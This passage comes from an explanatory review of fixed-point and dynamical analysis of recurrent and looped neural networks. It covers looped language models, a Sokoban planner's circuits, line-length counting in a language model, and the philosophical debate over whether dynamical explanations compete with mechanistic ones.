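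Settling doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, trained small looped transformers to add four-digit numbers in four loops, then ran them for more. When a network normalized only the input to each update (rescaled it to a standard size), its state grew until accuracy collapsed. Normalizing the whole state kept it bounded, but it soon settled at points that gave wrong answers. Yang and colleagues then trained Ouro with a penalty that keeps the eigenvalues of the Jacobian small, and varied the number of loops. After eight loops, its accuracy on GSM8K was 8.26% below its peak, compared with 20.47% for ordinary Ouro.

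Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, discuss a more practical test of whether a state has settled. A transformer stores information about each token, called keys and values, and uses it when processing later tokens. A looped model normally stores a separate set for every loop, but if the states have reached a fixed point, the last set should be enough. Keeping only that set barely changes Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, so later tokens in Huginn seem to need only the final states of earlier ones. Ouro's accuracy collapses under the same change. In a 1.6-billion-parameter model that Huang, Shi and colleagues trained with a fixed number of loops and gradients through all of them, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 21.2%.

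### Does oscillation do any work?

A token's state can oscillate for a long time before reaching a fixed point, so oscillation may matter even though permanent orbits are rare. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, asked whether oscillation contributes to the computation or only delays settling. Instead of language models, they studied two small networks that solve Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly updating a state. FPRM has 7 million parameters and stops when its state has almost stopped changing, and HRM has 27 million parameters.

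They linearized each network around fixed points that correspond to correct solutions. In FPRM, the slowest mode flipped to the opposite side of the fixed point at nearly every step. In HRM it spiralled slowly inwards, turning about 4 degrees per step. Let u be the size of the displacement in FPRM's flipping mode, measured with the left eigenvector, and e the rest of the displacement. Then

u(t+1) = -r u(t)

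e(t+1) = A e(t) + B u(t)

The slow mode does not depend on e, but it drives e and can slow its decay. For example, suppose e is a single number, A = 0.5, B = 1, and u and e both start at 1. Without u, e would halve at every step and fall to about a millionth after 20 steps. With u and r = 0.95, the size of e is still about 0.25 after 20 steps.

To test this in the real networks, Park and Rusch waited until the state was near the solution, removed the slow mode once, and let the unmodified network continue. The change in settling time closely matched the linear prediction. Removing the mode reduced the median settling time from 218 to 162 layer evaluations in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM, so the oscillation mainly delays settling late in the process.

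FPRM's flipping motion seems to matter before the network's answer stabilizes. In a second experiment, Park and Rusch halved this motion at every step from a chosen moment onwards. When they started before the answer had stabilized, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points. Removing the same amount of motion in a direction that does not oscillate lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Halving the flipping motion only after the answer had stabilized did not change accuracy.

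The early effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 13.1 points. The early and late effects may also involve different modes, because the researchers estimated the early direction from recent updates rather than from a Jacobian at the solution. The experiment also doesn't show what the oscillation contributes. Still, the result is a reason for caution about damping, which *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proposes as a remedy for oscillation around a fixed point. In the simplest form of damping, the network moves only part of the way to its next state. With half steps, an eigenvalue λ becomes (1 + λ)/2, so -0.98 becomes 0.01. The fixed point stays where it is, but the oscillation almost disappears, including any part the network needs.

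### Training a model to reach equilibrium

A model can also be built around its fixed point from the start. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, introduced Attractor Models, in which an ordinary transformer, the backbone, first proposes an output y₀. A smaller module T then refines the proposal, and a solver searches for the output y* that satisfies

y* = T(y*, y₀)

Training requires knowing how y* changes with each weight θ in the refining module. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives

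dy*/dθ = (I - J)⁻¹ ∂T/∂θ

where J is the Jacobian of T at the fixed point. The path to the fixed point does not appear in this formula, so training needs no more memory for many loops than for a few. For language models, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad simplify further and leave out the inverse. With a single variable and J = 0.2, this replaces a factor of 1.25 with 1. In a model with 60 million parameters, the exact gradient improved perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) only from 34.05 to 33.91, and used 4.8 times as much memory.

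The larger Attractor Models predicted text better than ordinary transformers and Parcae models of the same size. They also needed 25 to 31% less computation to train than Parcae. The results for the largest size were as follows, where Lambada is a test of predicting the last word of a passage:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity on Lambada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 770 million | 13.08 | 22.37 |
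| Parcae | 770 million | 12.49 | 19.71 |
| Attractor Model | 770 million | 12.09 | 15.21 |
| Transformer trained on twice as much text | 1.3 billion | 11.95 | 17.26 |

An Attractor Model with 27 million parameters solved 91.4% of a set of hard Sudokus and 93.1% of a set of mazes. A version with 7 million parameters solved 54.3% and 46.7%, less than an earlier looped network of the same size.

In the language models, the loop was almost unnecessary after training. By then, the backbone's first proposal had moved so close to the fixed point that a single refinement step gave the best results, and the proposal alone was nearly as good. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalization. It lets the models run with little compute, but it limits what fixed-point analysis can explain, because most of the computation that finds the answer now happens in the backbone, where every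 layer has its own weights and the method does not apply.

### A fixed point that keeps moving

The Continuous Thought Machine is an image classifier whose update rule keeps changing as it runs. It updates 4,096 units over 50 steps and keeps a memory of which units have been active together. It uses this memory to determine where in the image to look next and to produce its final answer. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* freezes the memory at each step, which turns the update into an ordinary map with a fixed point. The state trails this moving fixed point by one step, with an average distance of 5.9 from the previous step's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one.

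Much of this lag follows from the attraction. One update typically reduces the distance to the frozen fixed point to 0.11 of its previous value, which would reduce 41.4 to about 4.6. But by then the fixed point has moved, so the state never reaches it.

The untrained version of the network mentioned earlier also had attracting fixed points, so stability alone is no evidence that the network learned to follow an attractor. In a closer comparison, which combined the trained image features with an untrained loop, the largest eigenvalue had a median magnitude of 0.24, compared with 0.15 after training, so training strengthened an existing attraction. The same caution applies to looped language models, because Blayney and colleagues found that untrained 12-layer models with input injection also settled under most kinds of normalization.

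Training made the dynamics much more non-normal. In the trained network, a single update could stretch some displacements about threefold even though every mode decays, which resembles the hidden feedforward chains discussed earlier. A unit's position in the chain did not predict when its activity peaked (the correlation was only -0.08), so the chain does not seem to explain why a wave of activity travels across the units. The function of the non-normality remains unknown.

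In another experiment, freezing the state after step 4 while the memory kept accumulating made the network more confident but reduced its accuracy from 73% to 28%. Freezing the state after step 10 or 20 reduced accuracy to 2 or 3%. The classifier therefore depends on the variety of states along its path, which no single resting state could replace.

### From convergence to an algorithm

Fixed points revealed algorithms in small networks because the networks had several of them, or a continuous line of them, and inputs moved the state from one to another. Saddles between eight attractors explained how a pulse flips a bit, and a line attractor explained how a network scores a review word by word. A looped language model, by contrast, receives the whole text before the first loop, and its input stays the same after that. If every starting state leads to the same fixed point, that point represents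 the result of the computation. Many procedures can converge on the same result, so finding the point does not reveal which procedure the model uses.

The formula used to train Attractor Models suggests one way to learn more. Applied to Huginn's input instead of to weights, it becomes

ds*/de = (I - J)⁻¹ ∂R/∂e

This derivative would show how a small change in the representation of the text shifts the final state, much as a selection vector shows how a pulse shifts the state along a line attractor. Huang, Shi and colleagues use such derivatives to train models rather than to explain them, as do Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad. Even if used for explanation, the derivatives would describe only small changes around one text.

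*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for intermediate steps more directly, by translating Huginn's states into words while the model did arithmetic. It found little evidence of a structured sequence of reasoning steps, but the translation might miss steps that take another form. Of the studies of looped networks, Park and Rusch's comes closest to the standard of the small-network work, because it used the linearized dynamics to predict the effect of an intervention and then tested that prediction. However, the prediction was only about how soon the network settles and doesn't explain how it solves a Sudoku.

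## Do dynamical explanations compete with features and circuits?

When Sussillo and Barak developed their method, philosophers and neuroscientists were already arguing about whether a dynamical explanation, which gives a rule for how the whole system changes, can be enough, or whether an explanation has to identify the system's parts and connections. The same question arises for any trained network that has both a set of fixed points and a wiring diagram.

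### Cells and connections, or population spaces

The Sherringtonian view explains thinking and deciding in terms of specific neurons and their connections, just as Charles Sherrington explained reflexes by tracing the neurons that carry them out. The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, whose networks store each memory as a stable state of the whole population of neurons. On this view, a representation is a region of the population's state space, and a computation is a movement through that space or a mapping from one space to another.

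Both views offer an explanation of how a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving. The Sherringtonian explanation follows the signal from cell to cell. Neurons in a visual area called MT respond to motion, neurons in a parietal area called LIP add up the input they receive, and the monkey moves its eyes once the total reaches a threshold. But many LIP neurons don't individually show a running total, which appears only when researchers combine the activity of many cells. A Hopfieldian therefore explains the decision by the position of the population state and treats single neurons' responses as a consequence.

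Hopfieldians accept that connections matter, but they hold that connections explain the population space, which in turn explains the behavior. Similarly, a throw explains a ball's speed, which explains why a window broke. One argument for this order is that we can redescribe any circuit of specialized cells as movement through a state space, but we can't describe a population whose cells have no separate roles as a circuit of specialized cells. This shows that the Hopfieldian vocabulary covers more systems, but not that it explains more about them, because a vocabulary that fits every system may only redescribe them.

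### Do a model's variables have to be parts?

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, made this suspicion precise. They argue that a dynamical model explains a phenomenon only if its variables plausibly correspond to components of the mechanism, or to what those components do, and the dependencies between variables plausibly correspond to causal relations. Prediction alone is not enough, since a tide table predicts the tides well without explaining them.

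One of their test cases is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of two-handed coordination. If people wag their two index fingers in alternation and gradually speed up, the fingers suddenly begin to move in step. The model has a single variable φ, the difference between the fingers' positions in their cycles:

dφ/dt = -a sin φ - 2b sin 2φ

Moving in step corresponds to φ = 0 and alternation to φ = 180 degrees. The slope at 180 degrees is a - 4b, so alternation is stable only while b is greater than a/4. At 0 the slope is -a - 4b, which is always negative. Faster movement lowers b relative to a, so alternation eventually becomes unstable and the fingers fall into step. This is a fixed-point analysis of behavior, and it predicts the switch well. But φ is not a part of the brain or the hand, so by Kaplan and Craver's standard the equation describes the switch without explaining it.

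Kaplan and Craver were arguing partly against Chemero and Silberstein (2008), who had defended such models in *After the Philosophy of Mind*. Chemero and Silberstein consider a model a sufficient explanation if it accurately describes what happened and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. In one example, two people sit facing each other and move their fingers at a comfortable pace. Their movements synchronize when their eyes are open and drift apart when they are closed. A model of this coordination needs only one parameter, whether the eyes are open, and can leave out the retina, the neurons and the muscles.

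Chemero and Silberstein also accept that the same system can have both a dynamical and a mechanistic explanation, with neither more fundamental. But they suspect that strongly nonlinear systems are hard to divide into parts with separate functions. Trained networks make this less clear, because even a linear network divides neatly only into modes, each of which usually involves all the units. In Driscoll's multitask networks, which were nonlinear, silencing clusters of units still impaired particular tasks.

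### Explaining what different systems share

Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, has a better counterexample to the mapping requirement. Neurons with class I excitability start firing at a very low rate and fire faster as the input current increases. They occur in crabs, rats and many other animals, and differ greatly in their molecular machinery. There are more than 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen types of ion channel. In 1986 Ermentrout and Kopell proved that a whole family of models of such neurons can be transformed into the same equation:

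dθ/dt = (1 - cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) r

Here θ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle and r is the input. If r is negative, the equation has an attractor and a saddle-like unstable point, and the neuron rests at the attractor. The two points merge at r = 0 and disappear when r is positive, so the state keeps circling and the neuron fires once per lap. A lap takes π/√r time units, or about 31 when r = 0.01 and 16 when r = 0.04. The firing rate therefore rises continuously from zero, as it does in the real cells.

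The variable θ does not correspond to any channel or current, so the model fails Kaplan and Craver's test. Ross argues that the model nevertheless explains why such different neurons behave alike, because the proof shows which details make no difference. A detailed model of one neuron could not explain this, since it would not apply to the others. Ross accepts that such a model can explain why that one neuron behaves as it does.

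Both questions arise for trained networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found nearly the same graph of fixed points in flip-flop networks of very different designs, and a wiring diagram of one network would not explain that similarity. The parallel with Ross's example is incomplete because Ermentrout and Kopell derived their common equation, while the similarity between the networks is an observation that still needs an explanation.

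The mapping requirement is easy to meet for a single artificial network, because the analyst computes the fixed points from the actual weights, and in a low-rank network the variable κ measures how active a specific pattern is. In philosophy, Zednik's *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation* (2011) challenges the usual opposition between dynamical and mechanistic explanation by treating some dynamical explanations as descriptions of mechanisms.

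The requirement is more compelling for models fitted to brain recordings. Qian and colleagues' fitted model reproduced the activity of a feedforward chain very well, but its line attractor corresponded to nothing in the chain. Kaplan and Craver would reject the model for that reason. Chemero and Silberstein should reject it too, because it makes false predictions about other circumstances. A perturbation of the last recorded unit can persist for a long time in the fitted model but fades within a few time units in the chain. Perturbing that unit would therefore test the model by both philosophical standards.

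### When two accounts compete

Two explanations compete if they address the same behavior but predict different results from the same intervention. If their predictions agree, they may describe one mechanism at two levels.

The circuit and dynamical accounts agree for the low-rank network that stores one bit. With 1,000 units, the circuit account is a list of a million equal connections, and the dynamical account is the equation dκ/dt = -κ + 2 tanh(κ). If every connection is weakened by 60%, the summed input weights to each unit fall from 2 to 0.8, as does the coefficient of tanh(κ) in the equation. Since 0.8 is less than 1, both accounts predict that the memory will fade.

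Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat the choice between neurons, features, circuits and dynamics as a hypothesis. A method that searches for features will usually return features, whether or not the network's computation is organized that way. They recommend testing the neighboring levels, for example by checking whether the computation survives in the rest of the population when a single unit seems to carry a variable, or whether a few units are enough to produce a population-wide pattern that seems to matter.

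To show why contrasting interventions are useful, they describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on mice that had to remember a planned movement. During the delay, neurons on both sides of a frontal motor area stay active. One side alone might maintain this activity, both sides might maintain it redundantly, or each side might need the other. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly afterward. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. So either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other. This conclusion is about both dynamics, because a disturbed state returns to its path, and a circuit, because a connection between the two sides brings it back.

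The predictions must also specify the time course of an intervention's effects. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupted singing immediately, while permanent damage to the same region caused only a passing deficit. An account that predicted only "disruption" would be right about the silencing but misleading about the permanent damage, because singing recovered.

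Agreement between explanations also depends on which interventions researchers have tried. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a claim about a network's internals should state which interventions it covers and which alternative explanations the evidence cannot exclude. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, the two linear models of prefrontal cortex, one with changing dynamics and one with changing inputs, fit the recordings equally well, but simulations suggest that perturbing the population state would tell them apart.

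An account that makes no prediction about an intervention is incomplete rather than wrong. Langdon and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers used light to create a second bump of activity among a fly's heading neurons, and the original bump disappeared. We would expect this from a ring of states that holds one heading at a time, or from a circuit with broad inhibition. But only the circuit account predicts what blocking the inhibition would do. Langdon and colleagues conclude that low-dimensional descriptions of activity cannot generate testable predictions without links to causal mechanisms. That seems too strong for descriptions that include a flow, because Vinograd and colleagues used a fitted flow, without a wiring diagram, to predict the effects of stimulating the mouse hypothalamus.

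Explaining the sentiment networks requires both kinds of description. The line attractor explains how long a score lasts, but the state moves along the line only because each word has a positive or negative value. That value is a feature in the ordinary sense. Under either description, removing it from the input would stop the score from changing.

### A planner explained by channels and kernels

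The most detailed circuit account of a recurrent network is of one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network with three recurrent layers, each of which runs three times before every move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one value for every square of the board. The connections are small filters, called kernels, that apply the same weights at every square.

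Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 as path channels, which hold the plan. For example, high activity at a square in a channel for pushing boxes right represents a plan to push a box right at that square. When the researchers erased what the path channels carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing this information in the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. Editing the box channels changed the network's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases.

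The kernels show how the network builds its plan. Some kernels start short path segments next to boxes and targets. Others extend the segments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels pass back along a path until the path disappears. If two directions are active on one square, other kernels make them inhibit each other until only the stronger one remains. In a level with two equally good routes, one route soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the kernels between the two directions, both stayed active.

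This account identifies parts of the network and lets researchers predict the effects of changing them. The network had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, where paths are fairly short. Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40 by 40 level by multiplying the path-extending kernels by 1.4. A list of fixed points would not have shown them which weights to change.

Fixed-point analysis could still add to the explanation, because parts of it are already about dynamics. The competition between two directions resembles a saddle between two attractors. As in the flip-flop network, the state should take longer to leave the saddle the closer it starts to the boundary. Linearizing the network at the saddle might therefore predict how long it pauses before choosing between nearly equal routes. Earlier work found that the network often pauses for a few moves before acting, and that its plan changes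 faster during these pauses.

The factor of 1.4 may also have a dynamical explanation. If each square passed on 90% of its activation to the next, about 35% would remain after 10 squares and 1.5% after 40. Multiplying 0.9 by 1.4 gives 1.26, so the signal would instead grow until the units saturate. The real kernels are more complicated, but researchers could search for fixed points at different scaling factors to find out when long paths become stable and when false ones do too. They can keep the input constant for this search by showing the network the same board repeatedly. However, the state has 19,200 numbers on a 10 by 10 board, and every level has its own fixed points.

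The network's preference for shorter routes exists only in its dynamics. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations of the path channels do not encode a route's length. The kernels extend every path at a limited speed, so a shorter path usually connects the box to the target first and then suppresses the others. The researchers used this finding to make the network choose the longer of two paths. Someone who looked only for a feature representing length would have missed the reason for the preference.

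### One count, described twice

To continue a passage with a fixed line width, a language model has to estimate when each line is full. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model adds up token lengths and represents the number of characters in the current line as a position on a curve in a few dimensions of its activity space. A family of sparse features divides the same curve into overlapping stretches, much as place cells in an animal's brain each respond to one part of a room.

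Suppose one feature is most active at 30 characters and the next at 40. At 35, both are partly active. Moving the state along the curve from 30 to 40 is the same edit as turning the first feature down and the second one up, so the two descriptions predict the same result. The features make it easier to label and trace separate items, while the curve makes it easier to see that 35 lies between 30 and 40. The curve also shows that doubling a single feature would be an unusual edit, because it would push the state off the curve to a point that corresponds to no count.

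The curve also simplifies the next step. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads twist these curves to estimate how close the end of the line is. In a simplified two-dimensional version, a count of c characters lies at an angle of 3c degrees and a line width of w characters at 3w degrees. Rotating the count by 15 degrees makes the two directions coincide exactly when five characters remain, whatever the line width. A description in separate features would need a connection for each matching pair, such as a count of 55 with a width of 60, or 75 with 80.

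However, the curve is not a line attractor, because the model is a transformer and no single rule acts repeatedly to keep the state in place. The study is evidence that features and population geometry can describe the same representation, but it doesn't test whether fixed points would add anything.

### Suppression against selection

The accounts of context-dependent choice do compete. If the dynamics alone select the relevant evidence, irrelevant evidence still enters the activity patterns that can drive the choice, whereas suppression keeps it out. In the earlier two-variable network, an irrelevant color pulse displaces the state by about 1.4, and the displacement then decays. With complete suppression, the same pulse would not displace the state in the directions that can drive the choice. An experimenter could distinguish the two accounts by delivering a pulse and recording activity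 along those directions immediately afterwards.

Some interventions would not distinguish the two-variable network from a circuit that suppresses irrelevant evidence. Removing the network's context signal would leave its two intermediate units both active and canceling each other. Either pulse would then leave a lasting trace of 1, so irrelevant evidence would affect the choice. Removing the inhibition from the suppressing circuit would also let irrelevant evidence affect the choice.

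The competition is between two mechanisms, not between dynamics and circuits, because each mechanism can be described in both ways. Selection by the dynamics can be described as a circuit in which context changes the gains of units with opposite effects. Suppression can also be described as dynamics, since Langdon and Engel found a selection vector that turns with context in networks that they explained by inhibition. Researchers could settle which mechanism the brain uses and still need both kinds of description.

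### What each approach handles badly

Analysts often extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activity from a few directions in a large collection. The same activity can be described by different sets of features. For example, the state (1, 1) can be one feature along the diagonal or two features along the axes, and both descriptions rebuild it perfectly. Joshi and colleagues note that low reconstruction error shows only that a set of directions is a workable description, and that automatic explanations of features can score well even on random structure. According to Hu and colleagues, individual features can differ between training runs even when the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. Fixed points are less affected by this problem because changing the axes doesn't change their number or their eigenvalues.

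A list of active features also doesn't show how long an input's effect will last. It may show that a network has detected a positive word, but whether the effect lasts for 10 words or 1,000 depends on the eigenvalue of the mode that the word excites.

The main weakness of fixed points is that their number can multiply with every variable the network stores. A single one-bit unit has three fixed points, two stable and one unstable. Three independent units have 27, and 20 units have about 3.5 billion, of which about a million are attractors. That is too many for a search to list, and the list would obscure the fact that the network stores 20 separate bits. A description in terms of features needs only 20 directions. When a network tracks many things at once, it makes sense to find the separate variables first and then study the dynamics of each. This works only as far as the variables don't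 interact. In the Sokoban network they do, because the plan at one square depends on the plan at the next.

Fixed points also don't show which parts of a network to edit. An analyst who finds an unwanted attractor knows which state to avoid, but not which weights create it. Latent circuits and low-rank models can connect the attractor to those weights, although so far mostly in small networks.

No approach has yet fully explained a large language model, and some researchers now prefer to judge their methods by practical measures of success. Joshi and colleagues argue that these researchers still need causal claims. A tool that works on the cases its developers tested may fail on others. To predict when it will fail, they need to know what it responds to inside the model.
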